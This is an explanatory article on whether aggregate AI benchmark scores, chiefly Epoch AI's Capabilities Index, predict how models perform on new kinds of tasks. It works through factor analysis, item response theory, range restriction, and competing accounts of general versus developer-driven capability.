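# Whether aggregate AI capability scores forecast performance on new kinds of tasks

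## What an aggregate capability score is and what it can predict

An aggregate capability score is one number that summarises an AI model's results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example a few thousand school arithmetic problems marked right or wrong. A combined score is convenient because new models appear every few weeks and no evaluator runs every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes the best-documented score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 41 benchmarks. Commercial evaluators publish rival scores.

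People also use these scores to predict how a model will perform on tasks it hasn't been tested on. A firm may want to know whether a model can handle its insurance claims, and a government agency may want to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. No benchmark contains those tasks. Whether the scores predict performance on them is partly an empirical question and partly a mathematical one. The mathematics comes first because it limits what any evidence could show.

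### Many scores, one number

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The figures below come from data that Epoch AI published in 2025 on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems for strong secondary-school students) and FrontierMath (much harder problems, some close to research level).

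| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – | 98 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | – | 116 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | – | 9% | 2% | 134 |
| o3-mini (high) | – | 77% | 11% | 140 |
| GPT-5 (high) | – | 91% | 27% | 150 |

Many cells are empty because evaluators gain little by giving near-research mathematics to a model that fails at school arithmetic, or school arithmetic to a model that wins competitions. These gaps make a plain average useless for comparing models. GPT-4 averages 46.5% over its two results, while o3-mini, which is much better at mathematics, averages 44% because it was tested on harder benchmarks.

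Where the columns overlap, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 (the best models on one test are the worst on the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (results on one test exactly determine results on the other). When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. The term comes from human intelligence testing, where researchers found the same pattern more than a century ago.

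A positive manifold invites a summary. Suppose each model has a single hidden quantity, g, and each test responds to g more or less strongly. Rescale the results on every test so that the average is 0 and the typical spread is 1. Then

result on a test = λ × g + e

Here g is the general capability factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models. The multiplier λ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly results on that test track the factor. The residual e is the gap between a model's actual result and the one its general score predicts. If the residuals on different tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a correlation of 0.72. A test with a loading of 0.9 shares 81% of its variation with the factor, but one with a loading of 0.3 shares only 9%,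 so a model's general score barely helps predict its result on that test. The factor describes the correlations between tests but doesn't show what causes them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They adapt the idea of a single hidden quantity to scores that run from 0% to 100%. Their formula is

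score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, measured on the same scale, much as chess sites rate both players and puzzles. σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The predicted score is close to 0% when capability is far below difficulty and close to 100% when it is far above.

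The remaining symbol, α_b, is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The slope is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a narrow range of capability. It is shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. The slope acts partly like a loading, because scores on a benchmark with a slope near zero barely change with capability.

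Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate all three at once from the score table. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, compares the scores that the formula predicts with the real ones, and adjusts the values to minimize the sum of the squared gaps, with a mild penalty for extreme values. They left out models with three or fewer results, which gave them 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. About four in five of the table's 6,802 cells were empty. Models that took different tests can still be compared if other models link those tests. GPT-4 took both GSM8K and the OTIS competition problems, and o3-mini took both the OTIS problems and FrontierMath, so Llama 2 and GPT-5 are on one scale even though they never shared a test.

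The data don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande (a 2019 test of common-sense reading), to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a more readable scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves". Scores are informative only for comparing models, unless the scale is tied to an outside measure such as METR's time horizon (the human working time of tasks a model can complete).

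The formula treats each benchmark as one unit, whatever its size. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in half would roughly double its weight in the result. Exam designers usually avoid this problem by analyzing individual questions with item response theory, the family of methods the formula takes its mathematical form from, but question-by-question results are not available for many AI benchmarks.

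In November 2026 Epoch replaced the original fit with a Bayesian one, which yields a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best guess. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. It left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top with 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An S-curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score matches no finite capability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. The new index is sensitive to how much lower that score is, as Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

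All of this assumes that one number can represent a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues say this is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity. In their results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In the 2025 data, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (without extra thinking time) have the same index value, 138.07, but Grok 3 solved 56% of the OTIS mathematics problems and Sonnet solved 36%.

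### A task that nobody has benchmarked

Set the residuals aside for a moment and suppose that the formula holds perfectly. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. Both are OpenAI models from 2025. Take a task with a difficulty of 2.5 and, for illustration, a slope of 3. GPT-5 is 0.15 above the difficulty; three times 0.15 is 0.45, and σ(0.45) is about 61%. GPT-4.5 is 0.41 below, which gives 23%. Other difficulties and slopes give very different results:

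| Difficulty | Slope | GPT-5 (high) | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 99% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 61% | 23% |
| 4.0 | 3 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 4.0 | 1 | 21% | 13% |

GPT-5 leads in every row, but its predicted score ranges from near 0% to near 100%, and its lead ranges from 38 percentage points to just over one. The data supply the difficulty and slope for each benchmark in the table, but nobody has either figure for a task outside it. For such a task, a capability score alone can therefore predict at most how models will rank, not how well they will score. A better estimate of C_m would not change this, because predicting a score with the formula also requires the difficulty and slope.

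Trying the task on a model or two helps a good deal in estimating its difficulty if the scores land in the middle of the range, but surprisingly little if they land near the bottom. According to Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, the amount of information one question gives about ability is the chance of a right answer multiplied by the chance of a wrong one. This product is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.02 at 2%, roughly a thirteenth as much.

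The slope of a benchmark can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose that a model with capability 2.65 scores 2% on a new test, which is consistent with a slope of either 3 or 1. If the slope is 3, the difficulty is about 3.95, and capability has to rise by 1.3 units before a model scores 50%. If the slope is 1, the difficulty is about 6.5, and capability has to rise by 3.9 units. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, reaching 50% would take a little over two years if the slope is 3 and about seven years if it is 1. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them.

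The choice of curve also affects predictions near 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. But below a certain capability, the straight line predicts a score of exactly zero, while the S-curve predicts one or two percent and a gradual rise. Existing scores do not show which is right for a task that today's models nearly always fail.

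### Rank order, level and threshold

"Predicting performance" can mean several things, which have different requirements. It can mean predicting the rank order (which of two models will do better), the level (what share of the tasks a model will get right), or whether a model will pass a threshold. The threshold might be half the tasks, work good enough for an employer to accept, or enough skill to do serious harm.

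Predicting how models will rank on a benchmark requires the least information. The benchmark's difficulty isn't needed, and its slope only has to be positive. But once residuals are included, even the order can only be predicted with some probability. The Bayesian index now gives such probabilities for general capability, and Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. Even when the general order is nearly certain, the order on a particular kind of task can be different. Using the earlier method, Lee found this for software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led the general index by 166 to 164, but on software benchmarks it performed like a model with a general score of 164, and Fable 5.1 performed like one with 167.

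On the rival index, too, the top model isn't the best at every task. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first overall, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher at building interactive 3D scenes (1318 points to 1271) and on a robotics test (79 to 75).

Forecasting a model's level of performance on a task requires the task's difficulty and slope. Forecasting whether the model will pass a threshold can be easier or harder. Under the formula, a model passes the 50% mark exactly when its capability exceeds the difficulty, whatever the slope. To pass 80%, its capability must exceed the difficulty by 1.39 divided by the slope, which is 0.46 units for a slope of 3 and 1.39 for a slope of 1. A rough estimate of the difficulty is enough when the model is far from the threshold, but when it is close, a small error in either parameter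 can reverse the forecast.

A model can rank first on the ECI and still fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, on actual work tasks at Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

### Why close rivals are harder to rank

A high correlation can mislead even about rank order, because its size depends on which models are included. Suppose an aggregate score correlates at 0.9 with results on some task across all models, old and new. If both are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, models one unit above the mean on the aggregate score will average 0.9 above the mean on the task. Individual results will vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44.

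Suppose that only the models near the top are kept, and that their scores have a third of the original spread. The spread in task results that the score predicts then shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3. The spread of the residuals stays at 0.44, because selecting models by score does not make them less idiosyncratic. The total spread is now √(0.3² + 0.44²), or about 0.53, and the correlation is 0.3 divided by 0.53, or about 0.57. The score therefore accounts for 32% of the variance in results, down from 81%. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The calculation assumes that residuals are as large among strong models as among weak ones, which may not hold exactly, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the details.

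In Epoch's 2025 data, FrontierMath scores rise from 0% or 1% for models with an index below 130 to 27% for GPT-5 at its high setting. But the nine available results for models with an index between 141 and 147 show no rise. GPT-5 mini, at 144, solved 20% of the problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 146, solved 10%, and the correlation among the nine is about −0.5. So few results, several of them from one model at two settings, cannot establish that the relation reverses near the top. They do show that an index gap of two or three points is little help in guessing which model will score higher on a given test. People choosing between the current leading models are comparing within a similarly narrow band, while published correlations usually span several years of models.

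### Degrees of novelty

A task can also be new in different ways, and a forecast that works for one may fail for another.

The mildest form of novelty is new questions of a familiar type, such as next year's problems from the same competition. Difficulty and slope stay almost the same, so a level forecast is reasonable. The main risk is that a model did well on the old questions because it had seen them in training.

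The OTIS Mock AIME is an example of a new benchmark of a known kind. It appeared in December 2024, three years after the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. Nobody knew its difficulty or slope in advance, but a forecaster could guess both with moderate error by judging how much harder its problems were than those in the older mathematics tests. The forecaster could also make a fair guess at its loading on the general factor from how the older tests behaved.

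A new task type is a kind of task that no benchmark behind the aggregate score represents. All the benchmarks in the paper released before April 2024 ask a model to answer questions or solve puzzles. OSWorld, released that month, asks it to operate a computer by opening programs, clicking, typing and correcting its own mistakes. Someone with only the earlier scores had no similar benchmark from which to estimate OSWorld's difficulty or slope. The slope might even have been near zero, in which case the aggregate score would not predict how models rank on OSWorld either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that average accuracy on a dataset is weak evidence of how a model's abilities generalise beyond the test, a criticism that applies strongly to tasks this new.

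The furthest step is real-world use, where there may be no fixed set of tasks and no agreed scoring rule. A claims handler's employer, for example, judges the work by whether it was worth paying for. The capability score may also come from tests run under different conditions from those users encounter. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark scores depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the computing budget, and that evaluators often use settings unlike those in real products.

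## The view that one general ability carries over to new tasks

Nobody can look up the loading of a task that resembles no benchmark, but some people expect it to be high because they think a single ability underlies a model's performance on almost everything. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, named this position in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. Raising it makes a model better at everything, including work nobody had in mind during training. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers work on each of them.

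Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the benchmark data. He also recalls a period that looked like the deep world, when models trained only to predict the next word of loosely selected web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

### What supporters of the view expect

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds something close to the deep view. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compares GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction, and getting better at that fiction helped it little with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although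 it had never seen that exact exercise.

Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He says the aim is to generalise from these tasks, not to cover every skill. His view differs from Burnham's deep world in that breadth of training matters. In his view, a model trained only on fiction does not get the general ability, but once training is broad enough, performance on tasks outside it should improve too.

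Patel objected that companies are paying for training environments that teach models to use particular products, such as the messaging program Slack, which seems odd if models will soon learn these skills without them. Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic, which wants a variety of training environments. His answer is coherent, but outsiders who don't know what went into training can't check it, and his company sells models. He is also less sure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he says models already apply a good deal of what they learn from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

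An exchange from the time of GPT-4 suggests why one general ability might exist. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued for treating intelligence as a quite general faculty. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* replied that people share a general factor because they share an architecture, whereas AI systems can be built so differently that it makes no sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. A reader answered that all regions of a brain use much the same design of neuron, that the design varies from person to person, and that the raw amount of computation might play the equivalent role in AI. The objection about cars still limits the claim, because the models on today's leaderboards are much more alike than a chatbot and a car, and a general factor found among them describes only that population.

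### The correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI has published rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.73. (Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

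The deep view depends heavily on that gap being small. If mathematics and coding were separate abilities, scores on two mathematics tests would agree closely, but a mathematics score would be a poor predictor of a coding score. The loadings in the previous section allow a rough estimate of the gap, assuming that each test score depends on a general factor, a category factor and a factor specific to that test, all unrelated to one another. Tests from different categories then share only the general factor, which must account for 68% of the variance in a typical test. Tests from the same category share 79%, so the category factor adds 11 points and the remaining 21% is specific to the individual test. On these figures, the general factor explains about six times as much variance as the category factor.

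The between-category figure is also the relevant one for new task types, since a new type falls outside the existing categories. If it behaves like one more category, it should correlate at about 0.68 with any one existing benchmark. Its correlation with an accurate measure of the general factor would be higher, about 0.82 (the square root of 0.68), because averaging over many tests cancels out most of what is peculiar to each.

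Epoch lists two weaknesses in its own figures. The first is that some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, a change about as large as the gap between 0.79 and 0.68. The second is the spread of release dates, which raises correlations just as range restriction lowers them. Results on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), whereas Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024.

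*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) partly addresses this with newer data. It covers 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, that had results on all twelve benchmarks of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. Four of the twelve imitate paid or multi-step work, such as handling a bank's customers, and these correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Epoch found a similarly small gap in a different set of tests. When one work benchmark was withheld, the average of the other eleven accounted for 77% of its variance, though those eleven included the other three work benchmarks.

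Zhu then removed from every score the part that release date predicts. The leading factor's share of the tests' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall at all. A standard rule for deciding how many factors to keep, which compares the data with random numbers, still kept only one. So release date does not fully explain the general factor. However, individual pairs of tests can be nearly uncorrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04, in a small set of models, between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge.

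### How large the general factor is

Estimates of the factor's size vary considerably. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed models released between 2020 and early 2023 in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Ilić (2023) used a public leaderboard of open models and an older one, GLUE, in the preprint *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*. Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac then analysed a later sample in a journal article, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). The most recent large samples are Zhu's and the one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

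| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variance on the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | three factors instead of one |
| Ilić, open models | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | 0.84 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | – | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |

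The percentages come from different statistical methods and are only roughly comparable. They also come from different samples. The preprint's 85% is based on every model on the leaderboard, including many slight variations on the same original. The article's 66% is based on 591 models, which Ilić and Gignac selected from 3,862 by removing near-duplicates. The choice of tests is a likelier reason for the lower figure than this pruning, because larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results. Nineteen of the preprint's 22 tests are parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. The article's tests give more weight to mathematics, where some correlations were as low as 0.35, and its statistical model assigns part of the shared variance to a second factor for knowledge and reading.

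Even 66% is high compared with human results. Ilić and Gignac cite average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between people's results on different mental tests, and a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. They attribute some of the difference to measurement. Models don't tire, so a test can have thousands of questions and very little random error. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. They also acknowledge that their tests cover less than a good human battery does, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. On Epoch's more varied collection, which includes video and computer games, Burnham found that the largest component accounts for only about half of the variance.

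Burnell and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the others, which was reasonable in 2023. They identified three factors, comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with correlations between them of 0.22 to 0.51. Models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50), a trade-off that should not occur if one general ability carries over to new tasks. But 29 models are very few for 27 tests, and the three-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where statisticians usually look for 0.95. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* applied an analysis inspired by this one to 156 more recent models and found that a single factor was enough. The paper treats that result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

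### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", because Gignac and another psychologist, Eva Szodorai, had defined artificial intelligence as a system's capacity to complete *novel* tasks. A high score on a test whose material the model was trained on is better described as achievement, in the sense that a school exam measures what pupils have learned.

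Ilić and Gignac illustrate the distinction with Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman responded that IBM had built Watson for that quiz, and he proposed a new set of intelligence tests with two levels of difficulty. At the first level, programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the machine would have to rely on its existing programming, and Detterman would count only success at this level as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet the second standard, since developers know they should not train on the tests themselves. They also cite evidence that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new tasks, and they leave the question open.

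This distinction matters for forecasting. If the general factor is intelligence in this sense, it should carry over to tasks that training did not cover. If it is achievement, a high score reflects how much the training covered. Either could account for 66% or 85% of the variance on familiar tests, so those figures can't distinguish between them.

### The indifference of the indicator

Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who introduced the general factor (g), argued in *The Abilities of Man* (1927) that a general ability would show in any task. He called this the "theorem of the indifference of the indicator". To find out how much g a person has, he wrote, "any test will do just as well as any other", provided the tests correlate equally highly with g. He added that one could construct tests of "the most grotesque appearance" that would still correlate quite well with all the others.

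Part of this is arithmetic, since the residuals largely cancel in an average over many tests. If all tests correlate with one another at r, the averages of two separate batteries of k tests correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten tests in each battery and r at 0.84, the formula gives 0.98. Ilić repeatedly divided randomly chosen subtests into two batteries of ten, extracted a general factor from each, and found an average correlation of 0.99 between the two factors. This adds little support for a single ability, because the formula gives nearly the same figure from the average correlation between tests alone. Even if r were only 0.3, the two batteries would correlate at 0.81. The result means that the choice among similar benchmarks hardly affects how an aggregate score ranks models. It gives no information about a task unlike all of those benchmarks, and nearly all of Ilić's subtests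 came from the same exam.

Using g to predict performance on a new task requires a further assumption, that every kind of thinking draws on g. Spearman called this the universality of g. A critic, J. Green, suggested in 1912 that perhaps a tenth of people live in "universes of activity" where they keep meeting situations that no common test contains. Spearman replied that nobody ever enters a new universe, because even in the strangest situation a person can only notice relations between things and work out what follows from them, and the tests already require those operations.

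Supporters of the deep view need to make this argument for AI, using an equivalent list of operations that models have learned and that make up new tasks. Nobody has such a list. Spearman's own data also give reason for caution, because the loadings were not all high. Finding the opposites of words correlated with g at 0.71, but telling apart slightly different metronome rates correlated at only 0.32 in the same study. He also admitted that the tests of his day had hardly touched the understanding of other people. The theorem requires the new test to correlate with g, and a forecaster doesn't know whether a new task meets that condition.

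### The forecast this implies

If the deep view is right, performance on a new kind of task should correlate with the capability score before any developer has trained for that task. Going by Epoch's medians, the correlation should be around 0.8 across a wide range of models. Among models with a third of that spread in ability, the range restriction described earlier would reduce it to about 0.44, so a weak correlation among a handful of leading models would not refute the view. If the correlation were near zero across all models until developers began to train for the task, that would be strong evidence against the view.

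One experiment suggests that uneven preparation hides a common ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 fairly small open models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, tau averaged 0.51, so two benchmarks agreed on about 75% of pairs. With it, tau averaged 0.74, or agreement on 87% of pairs, and the largest component's share of the variance rose from 69% to 85%. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no training examples.

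Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark data reflect how much each model was trained on each kind of task. That fits a single underlying ability, but it complicates forecasting performance on new tasks. Model rankings agreed most across benchmarks after targeted training, so the common factor may be a capacity to benefit from preparation. If so, it would predict performance on unfamiliar tasks less well than performance after training.

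A case from April 2026 comes closer to the forecast. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train that model on security tasks, and its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the researcher Beren Millidge doubts this and suspects that the model received serious reinforcement learning aimed at such work. Even if Anthropic's account is correct, attacking software is close to writing it, so the case shows at most that ability carries over to a neighbouring field.

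Burnham proposes a cleaner test, which is to check whether results follow the general dimension on a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions have not leaked into training data. He names two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which would make the unusual tasks people hear about a biased sample.

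## The view that scores rise together because developers train for every test

In Burnham's contingent world, scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers do the separate work each ability needs. As an example of an ability that stayed separate, he gives AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that was superhuman at the board game go and could do nothing else.

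Suppose one developer spends twice as much as its rival on training for mathematics, coding and office work. Its model will probably lead on all three, and scores across many such developers will show a strong general factor. But that factor measures the developers' spending, so it gives no information about performance on a fourth kind of work that none of them has trained for.

### A component that separates Claude from the rest

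Burnham ran a principal component analysis on Epoch AI's benchmark data to see what is left once the general dimension is removed. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results, and used the best result when a model was tested at several reasoning settings. Many scores were missing, so he filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

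The first component explains about half the variance and is close to a plain average. Every weight is positive, and the twelve largest lie between 0.19 and 0.30. The second component gives positive weights of 0.33 to 0.42 to four benchmarks of agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Burnham interpreted a high score on this component as being good at agent tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague said of the component, "it's Claude". The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

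Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without extra investment in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. If scores rose together purely because of one underlying general ability, work that made Claude better at coding should have made it equally better at mathematics.

Burnham calls this only "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world, because the second component is barely larger than those he found in random data of the same shape. The five Claude models are also closer to one observation than five, since models from one company share much of their data and methods. Filling gaps in the data from similar models may have made them look even more alike. Still, the split persisted in the 2026 results described earlier, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 did better on software.

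### Thomson's dice

A general factor can also appear because tests overlap in the small skills they require. Spearman took the regular pattern of correlations between human mental tests as proof of a general ability. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to show that the pattern can arise without one. Each of his ten "tests" was the total of a set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five, so no factor was common to all ten. Two tests with 20 and 21 dice, five of them shared, correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

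Thomson and his students threw 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and the totals passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand boys to begin to distinguish these dice from a set with a real general factor.

He later developed this into what psychologists call the sampling theory. The mind contains a large number of small independent skills, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random share of them. Take 1,000 skills and two tests that each draw on 600. On average, 60% of the first test's skills, or 360, also belong to the second. Then

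correlation = shared skills / √(skills in test 1 × skills in test 2) = 360 / √(600 × 600) = 0.6

If all the skills in the pool are equally important, and having one makes a person or a model no more likely to have another, then two tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the pool have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂).

Let the 1,000 skills stand for everything that current benchmarks cover. A new task may need others. Suppose that it also uses 600 skills, of which only some come from the pool:

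| Skills from the pool | Correlation with one existing test | Correlation with an average of very many tests |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, even a perfectly measured capability score does not help predict performance on a new task. The existing tests correlate with one another at 0.6 in every row, so one can't tell from their scores which row a new task belongs to.

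A large leading factor doesn't show why scores rise together either. The essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes a simulation with a thousand sets of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, and for 43% with six tests. Burnham's finding that one factor accounts for half the variance is a stronger pattern, because it covers at least 18 benchmarks. But whenever all the correlations in a set are positive, a leading factor on which every test loads positively will appear, whatever caused the correlations.

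Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson assumed what he claimed to do without. If any bond can add to the score on any test, each bond is a small piece of general ability, and the theory replaces one g with "a gaggle of little gs". This seems right for the top row of the table. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. The sampling theory supports the contingent view only if some tasks need skills from outside the pool, and the theory gives no reason to think any do.

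Tredoux raises another objection that is harder to answer for those who hold the contingent view. The steps of a complex problem depend on one another, so something has to divide up the work and combine the results. If models have learned to do this in general, it should help them with any long task, even one that needs some skills they lack. Thomson himself warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction.

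### How release dates create correlations

Thomson assumed that skills vary independently, which is unlikely to be true of AI models because newer ones tend to have more of every skill. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Scores on two tests that share no skills will therefore correlate in a sample that mixes old and new models.

Suppose that release date accounts for 70% of the variance on each of two tests, and that the remaining variance on one is unrelated to the remaining variance on the other. The tests would correlate at √0.7 × √0.7, or 0.7, which is close to the median correlation between Epoch AI's benchmarks. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be zero. Release date is a confounder, a third variable that affects both scores and makes them look connected. It stands in for everything that changes from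 year to year, including the computing power used in training, which Epoch AI also names as a source of correlation.

Adjusting for release date doesn't show which view is right. If a general ability has grown each year, the adjustment removes part of the real correlation along with the spurious part. And if developers in the same year spend different amounts, a general factor will remain after the adjustment even if there is no general ability. The factor that remained after Zhu's adjustment is therefore compatible with both views.

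### What developers pay for

Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence for the contingent world than the Claude component is. Much of this money goes on reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business. Typical environments include a copy of Excel and a copy of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates.

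The interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and one estimated that a faithful copy of a product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

Some of this training closely resembles the tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that benchmarks consist, almost by definition, of tasks with checkable answers, which reinforcement learning also needs. He says teams at AI companies therefore build training environments similar to the benchmarks and "grow jaggies to cover them", meaning narrow peaks of ability. For similar reasons, *AI in 2025* describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real general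 improvement, leaked test material and training aimed at particular benchmarks and uses.

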